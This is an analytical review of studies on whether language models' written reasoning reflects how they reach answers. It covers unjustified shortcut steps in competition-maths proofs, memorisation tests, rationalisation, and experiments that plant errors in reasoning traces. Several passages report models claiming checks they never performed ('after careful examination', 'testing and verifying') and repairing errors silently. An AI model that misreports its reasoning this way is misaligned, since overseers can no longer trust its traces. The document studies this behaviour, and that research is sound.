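For n = 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off gave a = 3, b = 2, c = 2 in its fourth step, but then wrote 6 + 6 = 12 = 4(3), which requires c = 3. The slip is harmless because the equation holds with c = 3. In its ninth step, it tried one case with n = 2. Setting a = 1 and b = 2 makes the left side 14, so c² would have to be 3.5. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it found no solutions for any n ≥ 2.

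The team comments that the solution shows no such examination. One failed combination doesn't rule out the others for n = 2, and it has no bearing on n = 3 or any higher exponent.

A proof has to exclude infinitely many combinations for infinitely many exponents, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose that a solution exists for some n ≥ 3. Both 2aⁿ and 4cⁿ are even, so 3bⁿ is even, and therefore b is even. Write b = 2B and halve the equation:

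$$a^n + 3\cdot 2^{n-1}B^n = 2c^n$$

Every term except the first is clearly even, so a must be even too. Write a = 2A and halve again:

$$2^{n-1}A^n + 3\cdot 2^{n-2}B^n = c^n$$

Because n is at least 3, both terms on the left are even, so c is even. Halving a, b and c then gives a smaller solution to the original equation. The same argument applies to each smaller solution, but no positive integer can be halved forever and remain an integer. Mathematicians call this method infinite descent.

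For n = 2, the argument fails at the last step, because 3·2ⁿ⁻² is 3 and c can be odd. Remainders after division by 3 work instead. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, so 2a² leaves 0 or 2, and 4c² leaves 0 or 1. In 2a² + 3b² = 4c², the term 3b² leaves 0, so 2a² and 4c² must leave the same remainder, which can only be 0. Therefore a and c are multiples of 3. Then 3b², which equals 4c² − 2a², is a multiple of 9, so b is also a multiple of 3. Dividing all three numbers by 3 gives a smaller solution, and the descent repeats.

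Claude got the right answer without either argument. It had an example for n = 1 and a failure for n = 2, and "only n = 1" is the obvious guess for a competition problem of this form. The written steps are enough to explain the guess, but they don't justify Claude's certainty or the words "careful examination".

The task in a 1963 problem is to find the integer a for which x² − x + a divides x¹³ + x + 90. Qwen 72B chose to test a = 2, wrongly stated that the solutions of x² − x + 2 = 0 are roots of unity (numbers with some power equal to 1), and said that a = 2 had passed after "testing and verifying", though it never did the test. The test takes only a few steps. On division by x² − x + 2, x² leaves a remainder of x − 2, x⁴ leaves −3x + 2, x⁸ leaves −3x − 14, x¹² leaves 45x − 46, and x¹³ leaves −x − 90. Adding x + 90 to the last remainder gives 0, so a = 2 works.

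Finding the candidate is even easier. At x = 0 and x = 1, the divisor equals a, while the larger polynomial equals 90 and 92. So a divides both numbers and must be 1, −1, 2 or −2. The text doesn't show whether the model made this check without writing it down, remembered the answer to a problem that had been in print for sixty years, or happened to try 2 first.

In a 2015 problem, by contrast, the flagged step can lead to the right answer. The task is to add up 2ᵃ/(3ᵇ5ᶜ) over all whole-number triples (a, b, c) that can be the sides of a triangle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet began with the sum over all positive triples, which contains the series 2 + 4 + 8 + …. This series grows without limit, but Claude applied the formula for convergent geometric series and got −2. The team classed this as a shortcut because Claude didn't acknowledge in its solution that the step was invalid.

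However, the same invalid formula also applies to the triples that can't form a triangle because a is too large, and subtracting them cancels the error. With the other two kinds of impossible triangle subtracted as well, the calculation is

$$-\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{3}{14} - \tfrac{5}{84} = \tfrac{17}{21}$$

which is the correct answer. The cancellation is not luck. For any fixed b and c, only finitely many values of a satisfy a < b + c, and the difference between the two invalid sums equals the sum over those values. A solution along these lines would lose marks, but it contains a calculation that produces 17/21. There is no need to suppose that the model got the answer from somewhere else.

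### Checks on the result

The team used the 2024 exam to test whether memory explains the shortcuts. It was held in December, after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's November 2024 training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The team sampled solutions to 10 of the 12 problems. Claude, now acting as its own judge, flagged 17 shortcuts, and manual review confirmed 14 of them.

This shows that shortcuts occur even when a model has no memory of the problem. It doesn't give a reliable rate because the denominator is unclear. The paper describes five solutions per problem, or 50 in total, but reports 91 with right answers. The result also doesn't rule out memory on the older problems. In the same paper, Gemini 2.0 Pro correctly supplied a side length of 11 from memory when given the opening words of a 1997 Putnam problem. In an early search for silent corrections on Putnam problems, a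 Gemini model "deduced" that an answer was 28, although 28 appeared nowhere in its working and contradicted the previous step. The team took this as a sign of contamination.

The team also tested, in separate sessions, whether each model would recognise its own shortcuts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged a step as clearly illogical in all 13 of its solutions with confirmed shortcuts. Its thinking version did so in 5 of 5, DeepSeek-R1 in 2 of 2, DeepSeek V3 in 1 of 3, Qwen 72B in 3 of 10 and QwQ in 0 of 1. The team concluded that the strongest models are aware of making logical errors.

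Claude's perfect score on the 13 solutions with confirmed shortcuts is less impressive because it also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions. Picking 53 of the 69 solutions at random would catch about 10 of the 13 on average. The counts for individual steps are much better evidence that Claude could tell shortcuts from ordinary steps. It flagged 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcut steps but only 88 of the other 1,240, and some of those 88 may be genuine faults that the first judge missed.

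Still, a model that recognises a bad step in a later session didn't necessarily know it was bad while writing it, just as a person proofreading an old essay finds errors they missed when writing it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou's models also rejected inferences they had just used in their own proofs, so the mismatch is not unique to shortcuts. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that models may use different internal mechanisms to generate and evaluate solutions, which would make some of the flagged steps "lucky mistakes". They also say they haven't proved that the models are taking shortcuts rather than making honest errors.

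For the third check, the team took the 13 problems on which Claude had a confirmed shortcut and generated two new solutions to each.

| New solutions | Right answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a shortcut | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Without a shortcut | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 26 |

Shortcuts appeared in 65% of the new solutions, far above Claude's overall rate of 19%, so Claude takes them repeatedly on certain problems. Only 5 of the 17 solutions with shortcuts reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without.

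The main study could not have revealed this, because its first stage discarded every wrong answer. This was a sensible way to avoid studying plain errors, but it also removed the unlucky guesses and kept the lucky ones. If a model guesses the ends of 17 arguments and is right 5 times, a study of right answers includes only those 5, and the model may seem to have known the answers. If the same success rate held across all 215 problems, Claude's 13 confirmed shortcuts would be the successful ones out of about 44. This estimate is rough, since the team reran problems on which a shortcut had already succeeded once.

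Most of the shortcuts led to wrong answers. This weakens the explanation that the model used shortcuts mainly to reach answers it already knew, since those answers would usually be correct. Guesses or mistaken hunches fit the results better.

### Can the model answer without reasoning?

Mang and colleagues investigated more directly where the answers came from, using the small model whose flawed solutions they had classified. They made it give only a final answer, with no written steps, and collected 64 candidates using beam search, which builds many outputs in parallel, token by token, and keeps the most probable ones. They then checked whether the right answer was among the 64.

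It was present for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with a miracle step and 63% for those with other kinds of flawed solution.

Blind guessing can't produce such figures on the AIME. A set of 64 different candidates chosen at random from 0 to 999 would include the right answer 6.4% of the time, and even the lowest benchmark result is about five times higher. The model clearly has some information about the answer before it writes any reasoning.

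It is less clear what that information is. Mang and colleagues consider four explanations: the problems are easy, the answers are easy to guess, the model uses rough heuristics, or it remembers the answers from training. They reject the idea that the problems are easy because the model solves fewer than 20% of those on the harder benchmarks in a single attempt, even with written reasoning. They doubt that guessing or heuristics explain the results because the candidate answers aren't small round numbers, and because the model does about as well on OlympiadBench, whose answers include formulas, intervals and functions. They conclude that memorisation likely contributes significantly.

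Their own sample candidates are good evidence of heuristics. In one AIME problem, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and the task is to count the stack sizes up to 2,024 for which the second player can force a win. The answer is 809, and the sampled candidates include 1012, 675, 1350, 506, 1518, 404 and 809. To within one, these are a half, a third, two thirds, a quarter, three quarters, a fifth and two fifths of 2,024. The model seems to have worked out that the second player wins for a fixed fraction of stack sizes, but not which fraction. Another problem, about a triangle in a circle of radius 13, has the answer 468. Its candidates were 312, 208, 325, 1040, 338, 182, 156, 360, 390, 468, 910, 520 and 234, all multiples of 13 except 360.

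A model that had memorised the answer wouldn't need these other candidates. Memory might still have moved 809 up the list, and the test can't rule that out. But a model that can narrow the answer to a few dozen candidates from the form of the question has a good chance of guessing right without having seen the problem before. The OlympiadBench comparison doesn't settle whether the model remembered or guessed either. Its answers can in principle be almost anything, but the reported examples include 2 and 2n − 2, which are natural first guesses.

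The gap between 83% and 63% is also uncertain. The team doesn't give the counts behind these percentages, and its classification contains only 21 miracle steps. If the 83% comes from those 21 cases, its 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 94%, which just includes 63%.

The gap could also come from selection, because the team studied only solutions with right answers. If a model gets lost in a derivation and jumps to whatever result seems likely, it will be right mainly on problems where the right answer was already a likely candidate. The model will therefore do well on those problems when tested without reasoning. In most of the other flawed solutions, the written steps lead to the answer, so the model need not have been able to guess it beforehand. The same pattern would appear whether the candidates came from memory or from heuristics.

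The link between miracle steps and direct answers is a correlation, and the team says only that the higher figure is "consistent with" memorisation. The test for direct answers is a separate run, so it can show that an answer was available to the model, but not that the model used it when writing the solution. The test also counts an answer that ranks sixtieth of 64 as much as one that ranks first, although the lower-ranked answer is hardly available to the model.

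One of the team's examples of a miracle step looks like an ordinary search. The problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a complicated equation. The model first tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, which failed at n = 1, and then f(n) = n + 1 with g(n) = n, which also failed. Its third pair, which the team classes as the miracle step, was f(n) = n with g(n) = 1. This pair passed at n = 1 and is the correct answer. These are about the simplest functions to try, so the model could have found the pair on its third attempt without hidden knowledge. Its real errors came afterwards, when it checked the pair only at n = 1 and gave a faulty proof that no other pair works.

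### Did the answer come first?

Arcuschin and colleagues describe shortcuts as a way of making speculative answers to hard problems "seem rigorously proven". This suggests rationalisation, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes steps to support it. This fits the 1963 problem quite well, since the "testing and verifying" of a = 2 includes no actual checks and only presents the number as correct.

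The same paper tests for rationalisation better with factual comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In the example shown, it reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. With the places swapped, the right answer is "yes", but it still said "no" in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense. Either argument could seem acceptable alone, but together they suggest that something unstated favours "no". The team acknowledges that the wording of the question might instead change which facts the model recalls. Putnam problems have no reversed version, so this kind of evidence for rationalisation isn't available for the shortcuts in their solutions.

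Some of these shortcuts could be incomplete write-ups rather than rationalisations. In thinking mode, Claude took a shortcut on a 1988 problem about the rank of a matrix with 2n + 1 rows and columns. The answer is 2n, and the crucial step is to show that a certain 2n × 2n block has a non-zero determinant. Claude argued that this holds because the block isn't zero and a 2 × 2 piece of it has a non-zero determinant, which doesn't follow. There is a short valid argument. The block's diagonal entries are 0 and all its other entries are 1 or −1, so its determinant has the same parity as 2n − 1, which is odd, and therefore can't be 0. Claude might have found this argument, or checked a few small matrices, in its thinking section and then summarised it badly. This can't explain the 26 of the 34 confirmed cases that came from ordinary models, which have no thinking section.

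Ordinary overclaiming is often enough to explain such shortcuts. Published solutions to competition problems nearly always end in a proof, and a model that has learned from them tends to finish in the language of proof even when it doesn't have one. "After careful examination" may be a stock phrase that doesn't describe any actual examination. Writing "I am guessing here" would be more honest, but it wouldn't help the model reach the right answer, and training that rewards only right answers gives the model no reason to write it. On this reading, the steps in the 2024 example did lead Claude to its conclusion, but it had too little evidence and overstated how much it had.

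Another account falls between rationalisation and overclaiming. The model may lean towards an answer from early on without being committed to it, and this may make sentences that support the answer slightly more likely and doubts about it slightly less likely. Each sentence can look normal, but the effects add up. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of stopping to check a weak claim after each of ten steps. The chance that it never checks is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If its leaning cuts the 20% to 10%, the chance that it never checks rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The written steps still matter in this account, because an early sentence that goes against the favoured answer can change the outcome.

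The regenerated solutions help show whether Claude had already fixed on the right answer before writing or was only leaning towards it. Before the first word of the solution, Claude's hidden states are the same in every run because the question is the same. If those states had already fixed the right answer, every new solution should have reached it. Half of the 26 did not, and with two new solutions per problem, the 13 failures must involve at least 7 of the 13 problems. On those problems, the answer was settled only during the writing, but Claude could still have committed to it well before the visible jump.

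A finer version of this experiment would cut a solution off after each step, generate many continuations from that point and measure the share that end in the original answer. If the model settled on the answer before writing the solution, the share should be high from the start. If the steps gradually lead the model to the answer, the share should climb gradually, and if the model guesses late, the share should stay low until the jump in the reasoning. Probes of the hidden states could also be used to test whether the model commits to an answer before the answer appears in the text.

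## Experiments that plant an error in the trace

An audit can't distinguish a model that rarely repairs its mistakes from one that rarely makes them. To tell them apart, researchers take a question the model can solve, write an error into the trace, let the model continue from there and check the final answer.

In the apples problem (12 crates of 8 apples, 30 sold), experimenters might plant the line "12 × 8 = 86". The model has recovered from the error if it then gives the original answer, 66, and has carried the error forward if it answers 56. Any other number means the error upset the calculation in a less direct way. The experimenters need to know in advance which answer the error implies to tell these outcomes apart.

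The final answer doesn't show whether a recovery was spoken or silent, so someone also has to read the continuation.

### Early tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) added mistakes to models' traces as one of several tests of how much the models depend on them. A base model, trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant, wrote the mistakes. In one example, the task is to calculate 5!, and the altered trace gives 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 as 100 instead of 120. Models relied heavily on the trace in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied on it less, as one would expect if they can answer more questions without written steps.

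*Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (Gao, 2023) also found that models sometimes seem to ignore parts of the trace, and that larger models seem to do so more often. Gao describes the analysis as less rigorous than it should be, but later researchers adopted its method of slightly changing a number in the trace.

Researchers still use simple scores based on whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava, for example, include a test that replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes. With a planted error, a score like this would treat 56 and a nonsensical answer alike, and it would count an explicit correction as evidence that the trace is unfaithful.

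### What makes a model override a wrong number

Yee and colleagues avoided both problems by reading the continuations. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all long superseded, on four sets of school word problems. For each model and set, they collected 300 solutions with correct steps and answers, changed a number in each, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Three trained annotators then classified the recoveries.

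The team divides recoveries into faithful and unfaithful ones. The main text describes a faithful recovery as one where the model explicitly identifies the error, but the annotation rules also include cases where the model redoes the calculation without comment or writes the right value straight after the wrong one. In an unfaithful recovery, the right value appears with no visible source, or after text that makes no sense.

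One experiment compared errors of 1 with errors of 101. These are the results for GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems:

| Model | Size of error | All recoveries | Repair visible in the text | No visible repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79% | 51% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 98% | 81% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 68% | 3% | 65% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 90% | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 32% | 3% | 29% |
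| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79% | 7% | 72% |

All three models recovered more often from the large errors, which are easier to notice. For example, a total of 197 apples for 12 crates of 8 looks wrong even without an exact calculation.

In another experiment, the team replaced ten letters or other non-numerical characters in the text before the error. These typos didn't affect the logic, but Claude's recovery rate rose from 62–70%, depending on the problem set, to 98–100%. Nearly all of these recoveries had no visible repair. Claude could evidently solve almost every problem despite the wrong number, so the typos must have changed how much it relied on the written reasoning. The effect was smaller for GPT-4 and Llama. Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes had less effect on the overall recovery rate, but it raised Claude's visible repairs on GSM8K from 3% to 16%.

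The team also varied where the right value could be found, using GPT-4 alone:

- A copying error changes a number that the question or an earlier step has already given correctly. GPT-4 recovered from 95% to 99% of these.
- A calculation error changes a new result where it first appears. GPT-4 recovered from 74% to 79%.
- A propagated error changes a new result in two places, so the wrong value appears to have support. GPT-4 recovered from 26% to 54%.

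The model can repair a copying error without arithmetic by rereading the right number. To repair a propagated error, it has to override two statements that agree with each other.

One of the propagated errors shows how a count of right answers can miss a silent repair. In the problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The team wrote Samantha's amount as $123 in two places. GPT-4 used this to give Daisy $173. In the final sum, it changed Samantha's amount to the correct $125 without comment but kept Daisy's $173, so it answered $398. The right total is $400, and the planted error implies $396.

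### Do visible and invisible repairs have different causes?

Yee and colleagues base their main argument on dissociation, a method from psychology and neuroscience. If an intervention affects two behaviours differently, this is evidence that different mechanisms produce them. They found such differences between visible and invisible repairs in all three models, but the direction varied between models.

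| Change to the trace | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger error | More visible repairs, fewer invisible | Slightly fewer visible, many more invisible | More of both, mainly invisible |
| Typos before the error | More visible, fewer invisible | Slightly fewer visible, many more invisible | Slightly fewer visible, more invisible |

Llama's results for larger errors don't fit the simpler pattern described in the paper's discussion, in which anything that raised one kind of recovery lowered the other. GPT-4's results for propagated errors on the GSM8K and MultiArith problem sets don't fit it either, because both kinds of recovery were less common than with ordinary calculation errors.

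A single mechanism for detecting errors could also produce a dissociation. Suppose a model detects 60% of small errors and writes out the repair in half of those cases. Its repairs would then be visible in 30% of runs and invisible in another 30%. If it detects 90% of large errors and writes out the repair in 90% of those cases, the rates become 81% and 9%. Visible repairs become more common and invisible ones less common, even though the same mechanism detects the errors in both cases. The experiments are therefore good evidence that something other than detection affects whether the model writes out a repair, but weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that models have two distinct modes of reasoning.

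The invisible repairs are among the more likely cases of computation inside the network, especially as many of the problems take only a few steps. But the models could also have recalled the answers, because the problem sets were public and the team left the questions unchanged.

### Wrong thinking followed by a right answer

A reasoning model can leave an error uncorrected throughout its thinking section and then not repeat it in its answer section. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* that this happens very often after a planted error. They tested Qwen3-4B and three "R1 models", which DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace, ending right after a wrong calculation. The team put this opening at the start of the thinking section and let the model continue.

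In the main example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text adds 3 and 4 to get 6. The largest R1 model, with 32 billion parameters, continued with 16 − 6 = 10 and 10 × $2 = $20, and ended its thinking by concluding that Janet makes $20 a day. Its answer section then restarted the calculation with 3 + 4 = 7, 16 − 7 = 9 and 9 × $2 = $18, which is correct, and didn't mention the $20.

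On GSM8K, the R1 models reached the right answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 77% of runs. The team reports explicit corrections in fewer than 6%, but this figure counts any run whose thinking reached the right answer, even if the text never named the mistake. Corrections stated in the text could therefore be rarer still. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the models reached the right answer after wrong thinking in 41% to 58% of runs.

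Qwen3-4B behaved quite differently from the R1 models. It corrected its thinking in 42.7% of runs on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500, and reached a right answer after wrong thinking in 20.1% of runs on GSM8K. For MATH500, the paper gives this last rate as 10.8% in the main text but 5.8% in the appendix. The R1 models' rates are several times higher than either figure.

Phan and colleagues call this behaviour "hidden self-correction" and argue that the network detects the error internally. They tried four variations to test how robust it is:

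- They added the word "Wait" to prompt the model to check its thinking.
- They ended the thinking section straight after the planted error.
- They hid the question, so that the model had only the faulty trace when it wrote its answer.
- They made the answer section begin with "Based on my thinking above".

The table gives the percentage of GSM8K runs with wrong thinking and a right answer.

| Model | Original test | "Wait" | Thinking cut off | Question hidden | Fixed opening |
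|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 3% | 81% | 12% | 12% |
| R1, 8 billion parameters | 55% | 22% | 67% | 41% | 32% |
| R1, 14 billion | 77% | 31% | 78% | 62% | 55% |
| R1, 32 billion | 74% | 30% | 80% | 67% | 63% |

The rate drops after "Wait" because the models correct more of the errors during their thinking. On MATH500, "Wait" raised the rate slightly instead.

### Hidden repair or a fresh solution?

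In the ducks example, the model fixes the error without noting the correction, but the answer section contains every step needed to reach $18. In the terms used for the apples problem, this is a quiet repair in the text, and the network doesn't have to compute anything harder internally than 3 plus 4.

The model still had to write 7 where its thinking had 6. It may have detected the error, as Phan and colleagues suggest. But it could also have solved the problem again from the start, as answer sections often do, without noticing that its thinking was wrong. In the model's unedited response to the ducks problem, the thinking correctly reaches $18, and the answer section still works through the whole calculation again.

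The example suggests that hiding the question doesn't rule out this alternative, although the team concluded that it did. The trace still includes the 16 eggs, the 3 Janet eats, the 4 she uses for muffins and the $2 price, so the model can solve the problem again from the trace. Hiding the question does show that the models weren't ignoring the trace completely, because it was their only source for the numbers. The somewhat lower rates might come from traces that leave out part of the question.

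The fixed opening doesn't rule out a fresh solution either, because the model can still ignore its earlier thinking. In the example, the answer section begins with "Based on my thinking above" and then recalculates everything from the 16 eggs.

Cutting off the thinking is more informative, but the result favours the simpler explanation. Qwen3-4B's rate rises from 20% to 81% because the model can no longer correct the error in its thinking, so any correction has to come in the answer section. There it has the question, one wrong line and room for a full solution, so a high success rate on grade-school problems is not surprising.

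Phan and colleagues also tested whether the models remembered the answers. They had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers, names and settings. In one, Carlos collects 30 oranges, keeps 6, makes juice from 8 and sells the rest for $1 each. On the new problems, the rates were 69% to 72% for the R1 models and 49% for Qwen3-4B, up from 20% on the originals. This is good evidence that recall of the original answers isn't the main explanation. The models could still have solved each problem afresh, which would work equally well on the new problems. The rise for Qwen3-4B suggests that the rewritten problems may also differ in difficulty or style.

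A stricter test would stop the model from writing any working in its answer section. If its thinking ended at $20 and it then had to give a single number, an answer of $18 to a new problem would be much harder to explain without a calculation inside the network. Another test would hide the question and remove the 3 and the 4 from the trace, leaving only the claim that Janet uses 6 eggs. A model that re-solves the problem from the text should then answer $20.

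The team also has separate evidence from the models' hidden states that the models detect errors, including a direction that the team calls a critique vector. The results of the text experiments alone can be explained without detection.

### How far the error extends

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, placed errors in traces the models had written themselves. They tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes. Some were harmful, such as a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Others inserted random characters or an unrelated Wikipedia passage, or paraphrased the trace. They then sampled eight continuations from each altered trace.

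The models usually recovered. For most models and changes, at least five of the eight continuations gave the right answer on nearly every problem. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early changes lowered performance more than late ones. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps in succession, with some reasoning after each.

In many of the recoveries, the model expressed doubt in the trace. In one problem, the team inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, and the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was slightly more common in traces that ended with a correct answer. The study didn't count how many recoveries happened without any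 expression of doubt.

Paraphrasing, by contrast, removed much of the hesitant language, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. It lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it kept the meaning the same. Most models' traces also became much shorter. Lanham and colleagues had found no sign that the exact wording of a trace explained its benefit, but their models were not trained to check themselves in long thinking sections.

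This may help explain why Phan and colleagues saw so few corrections in the R1 models' thinking. GPT-5's planted openings are short and confident, and Phan and colleagues told it not to hint at an error. A model that continues in this style might be less likely to stop and check. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. In its unedited response to the ducks problem, the R1 model wrote four short paragraphs of thinking with no checks, whereas olympiad problems usually lead to much longer thinking.

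Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted longer passages and saw much worse results. They started the thinking section with empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly different question, or a wrong solution to the right question. The models could continue thinking afterwards, but their accuracy fell by up to 92% of its original level. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong solutions and full solutions to slightly different questions, but even then accuracy was at most about half its level without the inserted text.

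Differences between the experiments may help explain why these results differ from von Recum and colleagues'. A single wrong step conflicts with the rest of a trace, but a complete wrong solution comes with a whole argument and a final answer. The two teams also chose their problems in opposite ways. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, including the one with 1.5 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues took their wrong solutions from another run of that same small model and discarded any problem it solved in all five attempts.

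Yang and colleagues also read 30 cases in which a 70-billion-parameter model recovered after its thinking began with the planted opening of a solution to an unrelated question. In 16, the model detected during its thinking that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it recovered only in the answer section, by reasoning again from the actual question. In the other 5, it was right by chance. The 9 cases resemble the ducks example, but an unrelated opening contains no useful working, so the model can only succeed by starting again.

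### When the model copies the error

A planted error can also override correct working. *Process or Result?* (Cui, Hooi and colleagues, 2025) took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the final results but left the steps intact. It then gave models the question again, with the altered trace in the prompt as their "previous thought".

In one case, the task was to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. The correct product is 159,973,388,714,262, and the team changed the 8 before the last comma but one to a 9. R1 wrote out a new calculation that was correct up to its last addition:

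$$159{,}973{,}350{,}017{,}180 + 38{,}697{,}082 = 159{,}973{,}389{,}714{,}262$$

The two numbers on the left add up to the correct product, but R1 gave the altered one, apparently copying it from the prompt.

This is the reverse of a silent correction. If the number in the prompt had been right and R1 had made a mistake in its new working, the same copying would have produced a right answer after a wrong step. To a reader who saw only the new solution, the network would have appeared to correct the mistake internally.

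Bigger changes were easier to detect, as in Yee and colleagues' experiments. One model flagged a $3,000 difference between its own total and the earlier one, and rejected the earlier figure. The study is too small to support precise rates. It used six word problems, and R1 stopped without answering three of them. When warned that the earlier thinking might be wrong, o3-mini adopted the altered figures more often, but that could easily be due to chance.

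### Why models repair planted errors more often than their own

Phan and colleagues also checked unedited runs, where right answers after wrong thinking were much rarer, making up only 0.2% to 1.9% of runs on GSM8K. But the thinking was correct in most runs, so a fairer comparison counts only the runs where the thinking ended in a wrong answer.

| Model | Unedited runs with wrong thinking | Share of these with a right answer | Same share after a planted error |
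|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 5% | About 35% |
| R1, 8 billion parameters | 17.5% | 11% | 55% to 59% |
| R1, 14 billion | 7.3% | 7% | 77% to 82% |
| R1, 32 billion | 5.5% | 9% | 74% to 79% |

The last column has ranges for the R1 models because the paper gives only an upper limit for how often their thinking was correct. The unedited shares are based on few cases. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so 0.2% is about three runs and 1.9% is about 25. Still, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Depending on the model, a right answer was about five to twelve times as likely after wrong thinking with a planted error as after wrong thinking without one.

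The choice of problems probably explains much of it. The team planted errors in problems of every difficulty, most of which the models could normally solve. When a model makes an error on its own, the problem is more likely to be one it finds hard. If it misunderstands the question while thinking, it will probably misunderstand it again in the answer section, but it is unlikely to repeat a simple arithmetic mistake, such as getting 3 + 4 wrong.

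The source of the error also matters. GPT-5 wrote the planted mistakes, so the model being tested might have assigned them a very low probability. A model usually assigns a fairly high probability to its own mistakes, so a second attempt may well repeat them. The exception is a mistake that comes from an unlucky random choice of token, which the model should repair more easily because its next attempt would probably be right.

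A model might also trust unfamiliar text less. Claude's response to typos suggests that the surface of a trace can matter a lot. However, von Recum and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a model continued its own altered trace or another model's. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 98% of problems with traces from two weaker models, and on 99% with its own. The model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered on 65% to 68%, regardless of which model wrote the trace. These results suggest that the continuing model's ability matters more than which model wrote the earlier steps, but they aren't conclusive because a separate model wrote most of the inserted text in every case.

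Planted errors also represent only some of the ways a trace can go wrong. Yee and colleagues examined 74 of GPT-4's own faulty traces and found that 7 introduced a calculation error and carried it forward, like the errors in their experiments. Another 6 tried to skip intermediate steps in a way that resembled the invisible repairs. The team took these similarities as preliminary evidence that its planted errors were realistic, but the other 61 traces went wrong in different ways. A misread question or a bad plan may be much harder to repair than a wrong sum.

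## Small models whose traces a program can check

Audits and planted-error experiments depend on people or models to judge the steps, and the large models they test may have seen the problems before. Researchers can avoid both difficulties by training a small model from scratch on problems that a program generates. The program records every quantity in a problem and what it depends on, so it can check each step of a trace. It can also generate new test problems, including some longer than any in the training data.

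*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such task, iGSM, an artificial counterpart to the GSM8K word problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure how often a right answer comes with a valid trace.

### The manatee problem

Their main example has four facts and a question:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
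- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does the salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference solution takes five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees in the marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
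3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
5. Organs in the marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

The walruses don't affect the answer. The totals in the last two steps don't appear in the problem, so a model has to learn that ilea and salivary glands both count as organs.

A trace is valid if it passes four checks. Every symbol must be defined before it is used, each step must use exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes, the arithmetic must be right, and the trace must end with the requested quantity. Under the second check, step 4 would fail if it added the number of manatees instead of the number of salivary glands, even though both are 21.

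The checker is lenient in one respect, because it ignores how a step combines its quantities. In one problem, the model had to count the bones of 2 geckos with 6 each, 7 crocodiles with none and 1 lizard with 8, which makes 20. It assigned 8 bones to each crocodile and none to the lizard, calculated 2 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 1 × 0 = 68, and answered 22, yet the trace passed. The checker could also pass some faulty derivations that end in a right answer.

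The models have 124 million parameters in 12 layers, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The main one, the clean model, was trained only on valid traces without unnecessary steps, for problems of up to 15 operations (the manatee problem has five).

### Right answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues tested the clean model on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

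| Operations | Right answers | Right answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) | 20 of 49 (41%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) | 256 of 810 (32%) |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 (12.5%) | 397 of 1,193 (33%) |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 (21.4%) | 595 of 1,774 (34%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) | 750 of 2,361 (32%) |

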